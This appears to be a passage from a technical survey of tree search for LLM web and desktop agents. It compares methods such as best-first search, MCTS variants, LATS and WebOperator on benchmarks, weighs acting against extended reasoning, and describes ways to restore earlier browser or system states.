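The benchmark's annotators estimated how many actions a person would need for each VisualWebArena task. GPT-4o improved at all three levels of difficulty:

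| Actions a person would need | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 34.2% | 42.3% |
| 4 to 9 | 12.7% | 22.2% |
| 10 or more | 10.2% | 14.9% |

The gain was largest on the medium tasks, at 9.5 points. Koh and colleagues suggest that a depth of five suits many of these tasks, while the longest ones may need deeper trees. The five-action limit should make most of the hard tasks impossible, but the difficulty labels are rough estimates and some hard tasks have shorter solutions.

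Both agents in this comparison reason in text before they act, so the study shows what environment search adds to an agent that already reasons. It doesn't test environment search against Tree of Thoughts. That test would need a third agent that compared several written plans before each action, using the same number of samples but unable to try an action first. Yu and colleagues list two baselines under the name Tree of Thoughts, but they describe them as breadth-first and depth-first searches over the agent's decision space, so those baselines can't substitute for a search over text alone.

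Other methods also improved web agents at the time. AgentOccam, which redesigned the agent's input and used no search tree, scored 43.1% on WebArena. Koh and colleagues expected such techniques to combine with search but did not test this.

### Which parts of the search mattered

To save computation, Koh and colleagues varied the parts of the method on a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks. This subset was easier than the full benchmark for the agent without search, which solved 24.5% of it. Search also helped more on the subset, adding 12.5 percentage points compared with 7.5 on the full benchmark.

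| Method | Success on 200 tasks |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| Re-ranking of complete attempts | about 30% |
| Search with a budget of 5 | 32.0% |
| Search with a budget of 20 | 37.0% |
| Search with the true reward as scorer | 43.5% |

Re-ranking is best-of-n applied to complete attempts, with the same value function as the scorer. Five attempts used about as much inference compute as a search with a budget of five, and with compute equal, the search solved only a few more of the 200 tasks. The seven-point gap between re-ranking and the full search was measured with different amounts of computation. Still, the search kept improving with a larger budget, while re-ranking levelled off at about 30% success after roughly seven attempts.

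The true reward is oracle feedback, because it shows whether a state solves the task. Search with this reward solved 13 more of the 200 tasks, so a better value function could have helped on those tasks without any change to the tree. But the true reward is 0 on every unfinished page, so it can't guide the search towards a solution. A value function that accurately scored both partial progress and success might do better than the 43.5% success rate reached with the true reward.

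Averaging the judgements mattered about as much as the budget. Success fell to 28.5% with one GPT-4o judgement per page instead of 20, and was 32.5% with five. A path that scores below the threshold can still be correct. On one WebArena task, no path reached the threshold before the budget ran out, so the agent committed to the highest-scoring one, at 0.68, which was correct.

### From best-first search to MCTS

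MCTS updates a page's score with the results of later attempts, while best-first search keeps the first score. Yu and colleagues compared both methods with their own variant, R-MCTS, on VisualWebArena using GPT-4o.

| Method | Classifieds | Reddit | Shopping | Tokens, relative to no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.6% | 13.8% | 23.2% | 1× |
| Best-first search | 33.8% | 21.9% | 30.3% | 4.2× to 5.4× |
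| MCTS | 37.6% | 23.8% | 29.4% | 7.2× to 9.5× |
| R-MCTS, single judge | 40.2% | 25.2% | 31.9% | 7.3× to 7.6× |
| R-MCTS, debating judges | 41.0% | 28.7% | 32.3% | 7.4× to 10.1× |

Ordinary MCTS beat best-first search on two of the three sites and did slightly worse on the shop. It also used more tokens, so the table doesn't show which method is better when both use the same number of tokens.

R-MCTS makes two changes. The first lets the agent learn from earlier tasks. After each task, the program looks for the actions whose value during the search differed most from the value function's estimate of the resulting page. The model predicts what each of these actions should have done, compares the prediction with the page that appeared, and writes a lesson. The program stores the lesson and retrieves it when a similar task and page come up. The second change is to how the model scores the current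 state. It argues in one call that the state is promising, argues in another that it isn't, and decides on a score in a third.

With both changes, R-MCTS solved 33.7% of all VisualWebArena tasks, compared with 21.9% without search, using 9.3 times as many tokens. Most of the gain came from the search itself, since success was still 30.2% without the lessons about actions. The lessons also make the result depend on which tasks the agent has already seen on a site, while the agent without search had no such memory. Debating judges raised success from 19.9% to 23.6% on tasks that need at least ten actions, but lowered it from 50.7% to 49.3% on the easiest tasks.

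Many of the remaining failures came from mistakes that trying more actions may not fix. GPT-4o often misread screenshots, for example by picking the wrong item in a grid. It also mistook the cheapest product on the current page for the cheapest on the whole site. The value function uses the same model, so it may fail to catch these mistakes.

Yu and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to explore without an external tree. They turned each of 35 searches into a single sequence that includes the failed branches and the steps back from them. After training, the model went back from an unhelpful search page on the classifieds site and used the category filters instead. It solved 27.8% of the classifieds tasks, compared with 32.1% for R-MCTS and 22.2% for the untrained model. But the 27.8% includes the training tasks. The model solved 80% of those and 18.6% of the others, which are probably harder than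 average because the researchers chose the training examples from searches with high estimated success.

*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) combines MCTS with training. At each page, the model proposes several actions and ranks them by repeatedly picking the best one left. The search uses this ranking to guide its choices, plays each attempt through to the end, and backs up a final reward of 1 or 0. *Agent Q* also trains the model on the search branches to prefer actions that led to better results.

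On WebShop, search alone raised the success rate of an already trained shopping agent from 28.6% to 48.4%, close to the human average of 50.0%. Further training alone helped less, partly because the agent almost always chose from the first page of results. Search and further training together reached 50.5%, only slightly more than search alone.

The second test was on OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site, where a task takes about 14 steps. Llama-3-70B completed 18.6% of the bookings before training, 81.7% after training, and 95.4% when search was added. But GPT-4V provided the reward and also determined the success rate, checking the date, the party size, the contact details and the final click. As Putta and colleagues describe the method, the search can use the test's own scorer to identify which attempts have passed. An agent in ordinary use would need a separate judge that was just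 as reliable. Failed attempts on a live site can also have real consequences, and the researchers warn that mistakes in emails, payments or official filings may be hard to reverse.

### Searching one subtask at a time

A long task needs a deep tree, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth. One remedy is to divide the task into subtasks and run a separate search for each. *WebPilot*, by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, uses a planner to do this before the search starts. For example, to invite someone to a software project and report their email address, the agent finds the project, opens its member page, and then extracts the address. After each subtask, the planner revises the remaining plan based on the pages it has seen.

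Within a subtask, WebPilot uses a modified MCTS. In place of the exploration term in UCT, it uses a constant multiplied by

√(total visits to all children) / (1 + visits to this child)

The added 1 keeps the bonus finite for a child with no visits, so the search can continue along a good path without first trying every alternative. WebPilot also generates one action at a time and writes a short reflection on the result. If a click on "Settings" reveals nothing about members, the next proposal can take that into account. The score of a step is the average of two ratings, one for how well the action worked and one for how promising the new page is, so ratings of 8 and 9 give a score of 8.5.

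WebPilot reached 37.2% on WebArena, almost twice the 19.2% of the earlier best-first search. The two systems also use different planners and prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new search.

*Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) provides a more useful baseline. Its agent also divides a task into subtasks, but keeps best-first search and scores each page by its progress on the current subtask. The agent records which actions it has tried on each page and shares this record across branches. While it works on one branch, it evaluates unexplored pages in the background. If the next step on one of those pages is an ordinary link, the agent can open it in advance. It can type or make menu choices only when the search returns to that page.

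With GPT-4o, Branch-and-Browse solved 23.9% of WebArena tasks without a tree and 35.8% with one. Both versions had the memory of tried actions. Even the version without a tree scored higher than the full best-first search of Koh and colleagues, so comparing only the complete systems would overstate how much the new search helped. On VisualWebArena, Branch-and-Browse reached 32.7%, against 26.4% for the earlier search.

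He and colleagues also varied the shape of the tree. The table shows their results on WebArena beside those of Koh and colleagues on the 200 VisualWebArena tasks.

| Maximum depth | Branching factor | VisualWebArena, 200 tasks | WebArena, 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no search) | 1 | 24.5% | 23.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| 1 | 5 | 32.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 31.5% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 5 | 35.0% | 33.7% |
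| 3 | 5 | 35.5% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 37.0% | 35.8% |

In both studies, looking one step ahead at five actions produced more than half of the full gain. Looking at three produced very little gain, which suggests that the useful action was often not among the model's first three choices. The small gain also makes it unlikely that the search of Koh and colleagues succeeded mainly because it counted votes over 20 samples, since the three-action version counted them too. Searching more than two steps ahead added only about two points.

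In tests by He and colleagues, the full tree increased the average time per task from 8.2 to 12.4 minutes, while the earlier best-first search took 20.8 minutes. The comparison with the earlier search counts only successful tasks, because failed ones often got stuck in long loops. Background evaluation saved more time than the faster method of returning to earlier pages.

Two methods branch more on plans and less on single actions. *Plan-MCTS* (2026) searches over plans. It argues that earlier web searches, which branched on individual clicks and keystrokes, produced noisy histories that made progress hard to see. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) builds an AND/OR tree, in which some goals require all of their subgoals and others require only one. It searches the tree depth-first and executes an action whenever it reaches an action node. It then updates the tree with what it has observed, so an impossible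 subgoal can fail without ending the whole task.

### Searching on a desktop computer

OSWorld tests agents on 369 tasks in real web and desktop applications, some involving several programs. In 2024, Yu and colleagues used R-MCTS to raise GPT-4o's success rate on OSWorld from 11.2% to 19.4%. *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) reports much higher scores with newer models. Better models account for most of this difference, since the paper's comparison table lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9% without Agent Alpha's search.

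Among its changes to MCTS, Agent Alpha removes duplicate actions before it expands a node. Two clicks that are two pixels apart usually hit the same button, so trying both would waste part of the search budget. It also scores sibling nodes together, on a scale from −1 to 1, after observing what each action did. This makes small differences easier to judge than scoring each node separately would.

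The third change is to back up the highest value found in a branch instead of the average. Suppose three attempts through one menu score 0.9, −0.5 and −0.6, while three attempts through another all score 0.2. Ordinary MCTS would rate the second menu higher, because its average is 0.2 and the first menu's is about −0.07. Backing up the highest value favours the first menu, with 0.9 against 0.2. If the same actions always have the same result, one good path is enough, because the agent can repeat it. However, a single score that is too high can steer the search towards a bad branch, and later failures won't lower it.

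With GPT-5-mini, Agent Alpha's tree search solved 64.3% of tasks. Agent S3, which makes three complete attempts and keeps the best, solved 54.3% with the same model. Agent Alpha took an average of 1,117 seconds per successful task, against 313 for Agent S3. Tang and colleagues describe their comparisons as using equivalent compute, but Agent Alpha ran more than three times as long in this one, so it doesn't show how Agent S3 would have done with the same time and more attempts.

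Scoring siblings separately reduced success to 58.0%. Using averages instead of maximum values reduced it to 45.4%, below the result for three independent attempts, so a tree search that combines its scores badly can do worse than simple repetition. Increasing the tree size beyond five children per node and 20 rounds of search brought no further improvement.

With GPT-5.2, Agent Alpha reached 77.3%, above the human score of about 72%. The best competing result, 72.6%, came from a version of Agent S3 that made ten attempts with other models, so the gap between the two systems may not be due to search alone. Tang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to lost context in long tasks, missing knowledge of particular applications, and errors in restoring the computer's earlier state.

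## What environment feedback adds

In an environment search, each step ends with an observation, which can contain a fact that further reasoning could not supply. Experiments that compare acting with reasoning mostly favour acting, but several gave the agent feedback it would not have in real use or tested it on only a few dozen tasks.

### What reasoning cannot find out

Let h stand for everything the agent already holds: the task, its earlier thoughts and observations, and whatever the model remembers from training. Let F be a fact about the environment that h leaves open, such as which page of a shop lists a certain item. The mutual information I(F; z | h) measures how much a new piece of text z reduces the uncertainty about F, on average, for someone who already knows h. A model writes its next thought z from h alone, apart from the random numbers used in sampling. It is therefore equally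 likely to write z wherever the item is, and

I(F; z | h) = 0

The same is true of a thousand thoughts arranged in a tree, since each depends only on h and earlier thoughts. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) makes a similar argument about copies of a model that debate each other, and concludes that the debate needs new evidence from outside.

An observation can depend on F because it comes from the environment. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) write the average gain from an observation o as I(Y; o | s), where Y is the answer and s is the context before the observation. This average gain is never negative, and it can be positive even when further reasoning adds nothing.

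Suppose an item is equally likely to be on any of three pages, and the agent has no clue which. A search over reasoning paths picks the right page one time in three, however many paths it generates. If 90 of 100 paths end with the second page, the agreement reflects the model's bias, and the answer is still right one time in three. An agent that visits the pages in turn always finds the item. It needs one, two or three visits with equal probability, so two on average.

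The agent starts with log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty about which page has the item. The first visit removes 0.92 bits on average. Two times out of three, the item is elsewhere and one bit remains, which the second visit removes. If the agent only has to name the page, it can stop after the second visit, because two misses imply that the item is on the third page. Reasoning about what it has observed therefore lowers the average to 5/3 visits.

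### What reasoning can still add

The equation describes an ideal reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows from h, and no language model has done that. In the Game of 24, the four numbers determine which solutions exist, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from searching. Yet Tree of Thoughts solved far more of those puzzles than a single reasoning chain did.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss this gap between theory and practice. In classical information theory, a deterministic computation cannot create information, yet AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules of the game, without human examples. They therefore define information relative to an observer with limited computing power, who can learn something new from a computation. Reasoning can therefore help when h already determines the answer but the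 model hasn't worked it out. If h leaves the answer open, the agent needs an observation.

Kim and colleagues tested how far a model can correct itself without outside help. They took failed solutions to mathematics problems from two Qwen3 base models, cut them off at various points, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. The models recovered from around 15% of the failures, more than when they continued without the phrase, even though the phrase didn't identify any error.

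However, a model's own doubts are a poor guide to its errors. In four reasoning models, on average only 24% of the corrections that began with unprompted doubt came when the solution was wrong, and the rest questioned correct reasoning. Kim and colleagues argue that a tool result that contradicts the model's reasoning can expose an error directly, but they leave testing this to future work.

An observation doesn't always help. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) divides the agent's job into choosing actions and updating its beliefs, and models both as necessary for finding missing information. In the shop, opening the returns policy wouldn't show where the item is, and opening the right page wouldn't help if the agent misread it.

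*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports a small test in which a coding agent relied on an observation. The researchers hid an error message that the agent had already seen. In all nine trials, the agent ran another command and got the same error, recovering the missing information by acting rather than by reasoning. In nine trials with the message still visible, the error did not recur.

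### How LATS uses observations

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) adapts MCTS to agents that can act. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and presented it at ICML in 2024. Each round starts with the usual selection by UCT. In the expansion step, the program samples several actions, usually five, executes each one, and stores the resulting observations in new child nodes. LATS adds an evaluation step that scores each child using its observation. The simulation then continues from the highest-scoring child, expanding and scoring at each level, until the attempt ends. After the usual backpropagation, LATS adds a reflection step in which the model writes down what went wrong and what to try instead if the attempt failed.

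The program adds failed attempts and reflections to later prompts for proposing and scoring actions. It stops when an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

The score of a new node is

V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

LM(s) is the model's rating of the attempt so far. SC(s) stands for self-consistency and is higher for actions the model proposed more than once. The weight λ was 0.5 for HotPotQA and 0.8 for programming and shopping. For example, suppose the model rates a node 8 out of 10, and three of five samples proposed the action that led to it. With both numbers on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ = 0.5, the node starts at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The published pseudocode counts this estimate as the first visit, so one failed attempt through the node lowers its value to 0.35 and a second lowers it to 0.23. The model's judgement therefore matters most before there are any results.

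### HotPotQA and the answer key

HotPotQA allows a comparison between reasoning and acting because a model can try to answer its questions from memory or look things up. If the question is which of two magazines started first, for example, a search over reasoning paths has to rely on dates stored in the model's parameters. An agent with retrieval can search for both magazines' Wikipedia articles, look up a phrase within an article, and submit an answer.

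Zhou and colleagues tested both approaches with GPT-3.5 on 100 questions. Methods that sample repeatedly could make up to 50 attempts per question. RAP is the earlier MCTS method in which the model predicts the result of each step.

| Method | Reasoning only | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Repeated attempts without a tree | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 0.55 | 0.39 |
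| RAP | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LATS | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Retrieval made Tree of Thoughts and RAP worse, and LATS solved only one more question with retrieval than without it. A version of LATS that began with reasoning and switched to retrieval after a failure scored 0.71.

Zhou and colleagues point out that many of the facts the questions required were already stored in GPT-3.5. Observations could add little on those questions. They also conclude that search methods designed for reasoning don't transfer easily to actions. Retrieval probably also creates new ways to fail, such as opening the wrong article or filling the prompt with irrelevant text.

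The experiment used oracle feedback, which makes the two columns hard to interpret. Whenever an agent submitted an answer, the environment reported whether it was correct, and that verdict is itself an observation. In the three-page example, a text search that could guess again after learning it was wrong would also find the item in two tries on average. An agent that gets fifty graded guesses at a HotPotQA question is therefore receiving a lot of outside input, even if it only searches over reasoning.

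It isn't entirely clear which methods received this feedback. The paper describes the oracle as the general set-up for HotPotQA and states that the retrieval versions of Tree of Thoughts and RAP had it. The appendix doesn't list the feedback by method. However, the prompt for reasoning without retrieval has a place for previous trials, which suggests that the text version of LATS also received feedback when an answer was wrong.

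The combined version depends on the oracle even more directly, because it starts retrieving only after the oracle marks an answer wrong. An agent in ordinary use would need some other way to detect a wrong answer. Still, the combined version's score of 0.71 is the best evidence in this experiment that retrieval supplied something new. If the reasoning stage solved the same 62 questions as before, retrieval solved about nine of the remaining 38. But the combined version also had extra attempts, and the researchers would have had to give the reasoning version the same number to be sure that the observations were responsible.

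The results for Tree of Thoughts with retrieval are also inconsistent. The main results give 0.39 for 50 attempts, while a later cost comparison gives these figures:

| Attempts allowed | Tree of Thoughts | RAP | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The lower figure for Tree of Thoughts matches its result with 30 attempts, so it may have been copied from the wrong run. If 0.49 is correct, Tree of Thoughts answered six fewer questions correctly with retrieval, rather than 16 fewer, which is the same drop as for RAP. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a six-point drop could be chance. The LATS score also differs between the tables, at 0.63 and 0.61, and this difference is twice the gap between its reasoning and retrieval versions.

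Removing parts of LATS had larger effects. Without the model's ratings of unfinished attempts, LATS's score with retrieval fell from 0.63 to 0.37, about the same as repeated attempts without a tree. Replacing MCTS with depth-first search lowered the score to 0.42, and removing the reflections lowered it to 0.58. An answer is checked only at the end of an attempt, so even a search with an answer key needs a way to rate unfinished attempts.

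### Test results as feedback

The programming experiments are better evidence for environment feedback because the search had no access to the benchmark's tests. Each action is a complete program. The environment runs it on tests the model wrote, and the observation lists which tests passed and which failed. LATS skips the simulation step here and uses the share of passed tests as the reward. When the search ends, it submits the program with the highest value, and the benchmark's tests determine whether that program is correct.

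Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3.5 on the 164 HumanEval problems and on 397 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Reflexion, one of the methods they compared, makes one attempt at a time and writes a reflection after each failure.

| Method | Uses test results | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | No | 46.9% | 54.9% |
| Tree of Thoughts | No | 54.4% | 65.8% |
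| RAP | No | 63.1% | 71.4% |
| ReAct | Yes | 56.9% | 67.0% |
| Reflexion | Yes | 68.1% | 70.0% |
| LATS | Yes | 83.8% | 81.1% |

LATS and RAP both use MCTS, but only LATS received test results. It solved about 34 more HumanEval problems and 39 more MBPP problems than RAP. The methods also differ in scoring and in LATS's use of reflections, but these differences mattered little when neither method had an environment to act in. LATS solved 44% of 50 Game of 24 puzzles and RAP solved 40%, a difference of two puzzles, and they also differed by two questions on HotPotQA without retrieval. Most of the gap in programming therefore probably came from the test results.

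Those test results may not have required a tree. LATS generated up to 40 programs per problem, five in each of eight rounds. The paper doesn't compare this with the simpler method of sampling 40 programs independently, running the same tests and submitting the program that passed the most. On HumanEval, GPT-4 solved 80.1% of problems alone, 91.0% with Reflexion and 92.7% with LATS. LATS therefore solved only about three more problems than Reflexion, a simpler feedback method.

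Environment feedback can improve a search even when the environment contains no information that the agent lacks. The argument about hidden facts doesn't explain the programming results, because the program and the tests are both in the agent's context, and an ideal reasoner could work out every test result without running anything. The interpreter helps because it computes the results reliably, while a language model can make mistakes when it traces code in text.

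### Shopping with the benchmark's score

On WebShop, the environment does contain hidden facts, such as which products exist and what options they have. With GPT-3.5 on 50 shopping instructions, LATS bought a fully matching product in 38% of cases. ReAct did so in 28% with a single attempt and in 32% with the best of 30 attempts, the latter being three tasks fewer than LATS.

The average score, which measures how many of the requested attributes the product has, rose more clearly, from 59.1 for the best of 30 ReAct attempts to 75.9 with tree search. All the prompting methods in this experiment could act, so it compares tree search with simpler ways of acting rather than comparing acting with reasoning alone.

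This feedback would also be hard to get in real use. LATS updates its tree with the benchmark's reward, which compares the purchased product with the instructions. That reward arrives only after a purchase, so 30 attempts in a real shop could require up to 30 orders.

### More actions or longer thinking

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, compared the two uses of computation more directly. Their agent, based on Gemma 3 12B, made one attempt at each of 62 randomly chosen WebArena tasks, with a limit of 30 steps. They averaged the results over three runs. The agent reasoned briefly before each action and solved 23.8% of the tasks. The researchers then spent extra tokens in three ways:

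- More interaction: when the agent tried to finish, a prompt asked it to check the page again and continue if necessary.
- Longer thinking: before each action, a prompt asked the agent to wait and think again, up to four times.
- Per-step best-of-n: the model proposed three, five or seven actions at each step, and the agent took the most common one.

As the token budget grew, interaction reached at least 28%, while longer thinking levelled off at about 26%. Best-of-n gained the least and used the most tokens. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the new information the agent observes at each further step, whereas longer thinking only reorganises what it already has.

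The differences are small when converted into tasks. The baseline solved an average of 14.8 of the 62 tasks per run, longer thinking about 16, and interaction a little over 17. The whole advantage of acting over thinking is therefore between one and two tasks. Each method also had a smaller effect when the researchers applied it only once:

| Method, applied once | Success | Average tasks solved, out of 62 |
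|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.8% | 14.8 |
| Longer thinking | 24.8% | 15.4 |
| Per-step best-of-n | 25.0% | 15.5 |
| Check again | 26.1% | 16.2 |
| Check again and longer thinking | 26.3% | 16.3 |
| Check again and best-of-n | 27.4% | 17.0 |

Part of the gain from checking again may also come from reasoning. The agent changed its decision in only about 25% of cases. In one, it realised that the page already showed the right address but that the task was to change the address. It could have noticed this without a new observation. Repeated checks sometimes made the agent replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and success on the map site fell.

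Shen and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning and found that allowing more actions isn't enough by itself. The untrained agent solved 18.3% of all 812 WebArena tasks. Training with a limit of 10 steps raised this to 23.8%, but training with a limit of 30 steps raised it to only 19.0%. Increasing the limit from 10 to 30 during training gave the best result, 26.1%. When the limit was 30 from the start, the agent learned to explore aimlessly because random clicks sometimes came before a success.

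In a parallel experiment on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, the agent trained with a rising limit learned to take more steps and write less reasoning at each one. Sometimes it reasoned too little. For example, when asked for a code repository from 2022, it wrote that the one it had found was from 2021 but submitted it anyway. Shen and colleagues suggest that more careful reasoning at each step could prevent such errors.

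Both sides of this comparison used single rollouts. An agent could go back to an earlier page, but no program stored alternative branches, scored them or restored an earlier state. The study therefore supports the idea that actions can help more than extra thoughts, but it doesn't show that an environment search would beat a text search.

### Evidence from 2026

The closest study to a larger replication is *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026). They too prompted agents to continue whenever the agents tried to stop, and they tested five models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Most agents improved at first but then levelled off or got worse, and some did worse from the start. On search tasks, Qwen3-235B's gains were statistically significant up to a context of 112,000 tokens, but not for the next increase, to 128,000.

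Li and colleagues give two reasons for the declines. A long history can interfere with an answer the agent had already got right, and the agent started a new attempt at each larger budget, so it could fail by chance. Feedback from GPT-5 raised the scores, especially in coding, but didn't prevent the eventual decline. An agent that keeps every observation in one context may therefore stop benefiting from new ones. A tree search can leave failed branches out of the prompt, which should reduce this problem, though the study didn't test tree search.

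Other studies disagree about whether longer thinking helps. In *AgentGym2* (2026), the thinking version of Qwen3-235B interacted with its environment less than any other model tested and scored 5.31 points below the version without extended thinking. The two versions were trained separately, so the amount of interaction may not be the only cause. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) found that asking user-facing agents to think more in private did not reliably improve their performance. But *AgentWebBench* (2026) found that thinking consistently helped two smaller Qwen3 models with web search and question answering, though it used more tokens. Better reasoning can make each observation more useful in such tasks, because the agents have to choose which sources to query, interpret the replies and decide when to stop. Thinking also reduced the number of malformed requests.

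*Search More, Think Less* (2026) describes a research agent that gathers evidence through parallel searches. On BrowseComp, it was more accurate than an earlier agent, MiroThinker 1.0, and took 70.7% fewer steps on average. Its developers also changed the training data and the way the agent plans, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

The value of acting also varies with the task. *AgentCompass* (2026) found that how the number of steps related to performance depended on the benchmark. In *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests judgements about scientific ideas, agents often did better than direct answers when those answers were close to chance. When direct answers were already fairly accurate, the gains were inconsistent, and in many cases the agent did worse.

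## How to return to an earlier state

Most of the agents in those experiments only moved forward through a task, but a tree search must also return to earlier states. Cutting the context back to an earlier point always restores the text, but *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a program can undo changes to the outside world only in part, depending on the actions that made them.

A coding agent may run commands that delete files or install packages. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) points out that editing the agent's history does not undo these changes. Such an edit leaves the agent worse off, because its context then describes an environment that no longer exists.

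Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring a state exactly:

- There must be a full record of the earlier state.
- The agent must be able to write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A reasoning path meets all three conditions, because the program stores the whole text and nobody else acts on it. A message to a mailing list doesn't meet the last condition, even if the agent can delete its own copy.

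### Ways back and what each one loses

| Method | What it restores | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser's back button | The previous page | Usually some temporary page state; changes on the server remain |
| Reset and replay | The starting state, then whatever the repeated actions reproduce | Time, and accuracy wherever the site responds differently |
| Jump to a saved address | The page that the server returns for that address | Typed text, open menus, scroll position |
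| Snapshot of files | Everything on the disk | Running programs and their memory |
| Snapshot of files, memory and processes | The files and the running programs | Connections to other machines, and anything stored on them |

Many web agents have a "go back" action, but *WebRollback* (2025) notes that it undoes only one step. The action can also return either the page as the agent left it or a fresh copy. According to Google's developer site web.dev, the browser may keep a snapshot of the whole page in memory, including the data of the page's scripts. But Chrome for Developers' *Ensure the page can be restored from the back/forward cache* warns that some browser features prevent the page from being restored this way, and the browser then loads it normally. Instead of relying on "go back", *WebRollback* lists all the earlier states, lets the model pick one, and resets the browser to it.

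A saved address can lead straight to a page from many steps ago, but it restores only what the server and the browser have stored. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with unsaved drafts in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Opening the address again lost the draft in all three. Reopening the closed tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. It did not recover text from a rich-text editor in any of them. Drafts that the page had saved after every keystroke survived both methods. The Safari test used a different set-up, so Safari's different result may not come from the browser itself.

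Reset and replay, the method of Koh and colleagues, can rebuild temporary details such as a half-filled form, but it requires control of the server. They could reset the shop's database because they ran their own copy of the shop, which an agent on a public website can't do. The agent built by He and colleagues combines replay with saved addresses. It opens the nearest saved address on the path and repeats only the actions after it.

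A snapshot of files is enough when everything that matters is on the disk. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, saves the whole file system after each turn. To go back, it boots a fresh virtual machine from the saved files and restarts the agent's tools, so it never has to save the contents of memory. This method would lose a half-filled web form or the variables in an open Python session.

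The system in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) also saves the memory of running programs, including the browser's. Several branches can then start from the same half-finished page without repeating any actions. When the system restores a snapshot, it closes existing network connections, and each branch opens new ones. The system checks that the restored environment responds, and it can compare observations and test results from before and after the restore. According to the paper, these checks don't prove that the whole state is the same.

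Restoring a snapshot can also erase changes that the agent didn't make. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and a program then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the original file, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged. A search in a workspace that people are also using therefore needs a merge or a private copy.

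### The cost of unreliable replay

Suppose each replayed action succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others. A path of five actions then leads back to the right state with probability

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

If a search restores twenty such paths, it replays 100 actions, and all twenty restorations succeed with probability

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

On average, about two of the twenty fail. The table shows how quickly small error rates add up. In the last column, the program jumps to a saved address one action away from the target, and the jump itself always works.

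| Success per action | One five-action path | Twenty five-action paths | Twenty one-action paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 0.6% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 13% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 98% |

Real failures probably cluster more than this. A page whose contents change constantly may fail every time, while a static page almost never does.

If replay leads to the wrong page and the program detects this, it loses one branch and can try another. If the program doesn't detect it, it continues from the wrong page and records the result under the old node, so a good branch can get a bad score. Replay can also do harm when it works perfectly. If the path includes submitting a form, each replay submits it again, which creates a duplicate unless the reset removed the earlier submission.

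### How WebOperator goes back

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) presents a best-first search for websites on which some actions can't be undone. It treats following a link as safe, along with any action that changes only temporary state, such as the scroll position or an open menu. An action is destructive if it changes persistent state, such as data on the server or the browser's cookies.

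Before each action, a simple rule estimates whether it is safe or potentially destructive. Scrolling and clicking a link count as safe. Clicking a button or pressing Enter counts as potentially destructive, except for buttons with labels such as "back", "search" or "refresh". After the action, the program checks which network requests the action triggered. A GET request normally just retrieves data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something.

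The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first flagged. A false alarm does little harm, since it only makes the search delay a harmless action. Missing a destructive action is worse, because the second check can detect the change but not prevent it. The request type is also an imperfect sign, since some sites use POST for ordinary searches.

When the second check confirms a lasting change, WebOperator makes the current page the new root of the tree, marks every earlier state as invalid and empties the queue of untried actions. In the canned-fruit task, adding a can to the comparison list would probably trigger this. If it was the wrong can, the agent could not backtrack and would have to remove it with another action.

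Since a destructive action discards all the alternatives, the search generally tries safe actions first. If the queue gets too long, it keeps only the highest-rated destructive action. Koh and colleagues rated the page that resulted from an action, but WebOperator rates the action before executing it, so it can compare two destructive actions without taking either.

To return to an earlier page, WebOperator looks for the nearest checkpoint. A page qualifies if its address differs from its parent's and its contents stay the same after a refresh. The program then tries the path out in a parallel tab:

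1. It opens the checkpoint's address in the new tab.
2. It repeats the remaining actions, such as scrolling or filling in a field.
3. At each step it compares the page with the one it stored on the first visit. The element that the agent needs must still exist and have the same label and state, and the elements around it must match too.
4. If everything matches, the new tab replaces the old one. If anything differs, the program closes the new tab and picks another action from the queue.

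Comparing only the area around the relevant element lets the replay succeed when something unrelated, such as an advertisement, has changed. On a site that changes constantly, the trial may never succeed, and Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that the search then becomes a single sequence of actions.

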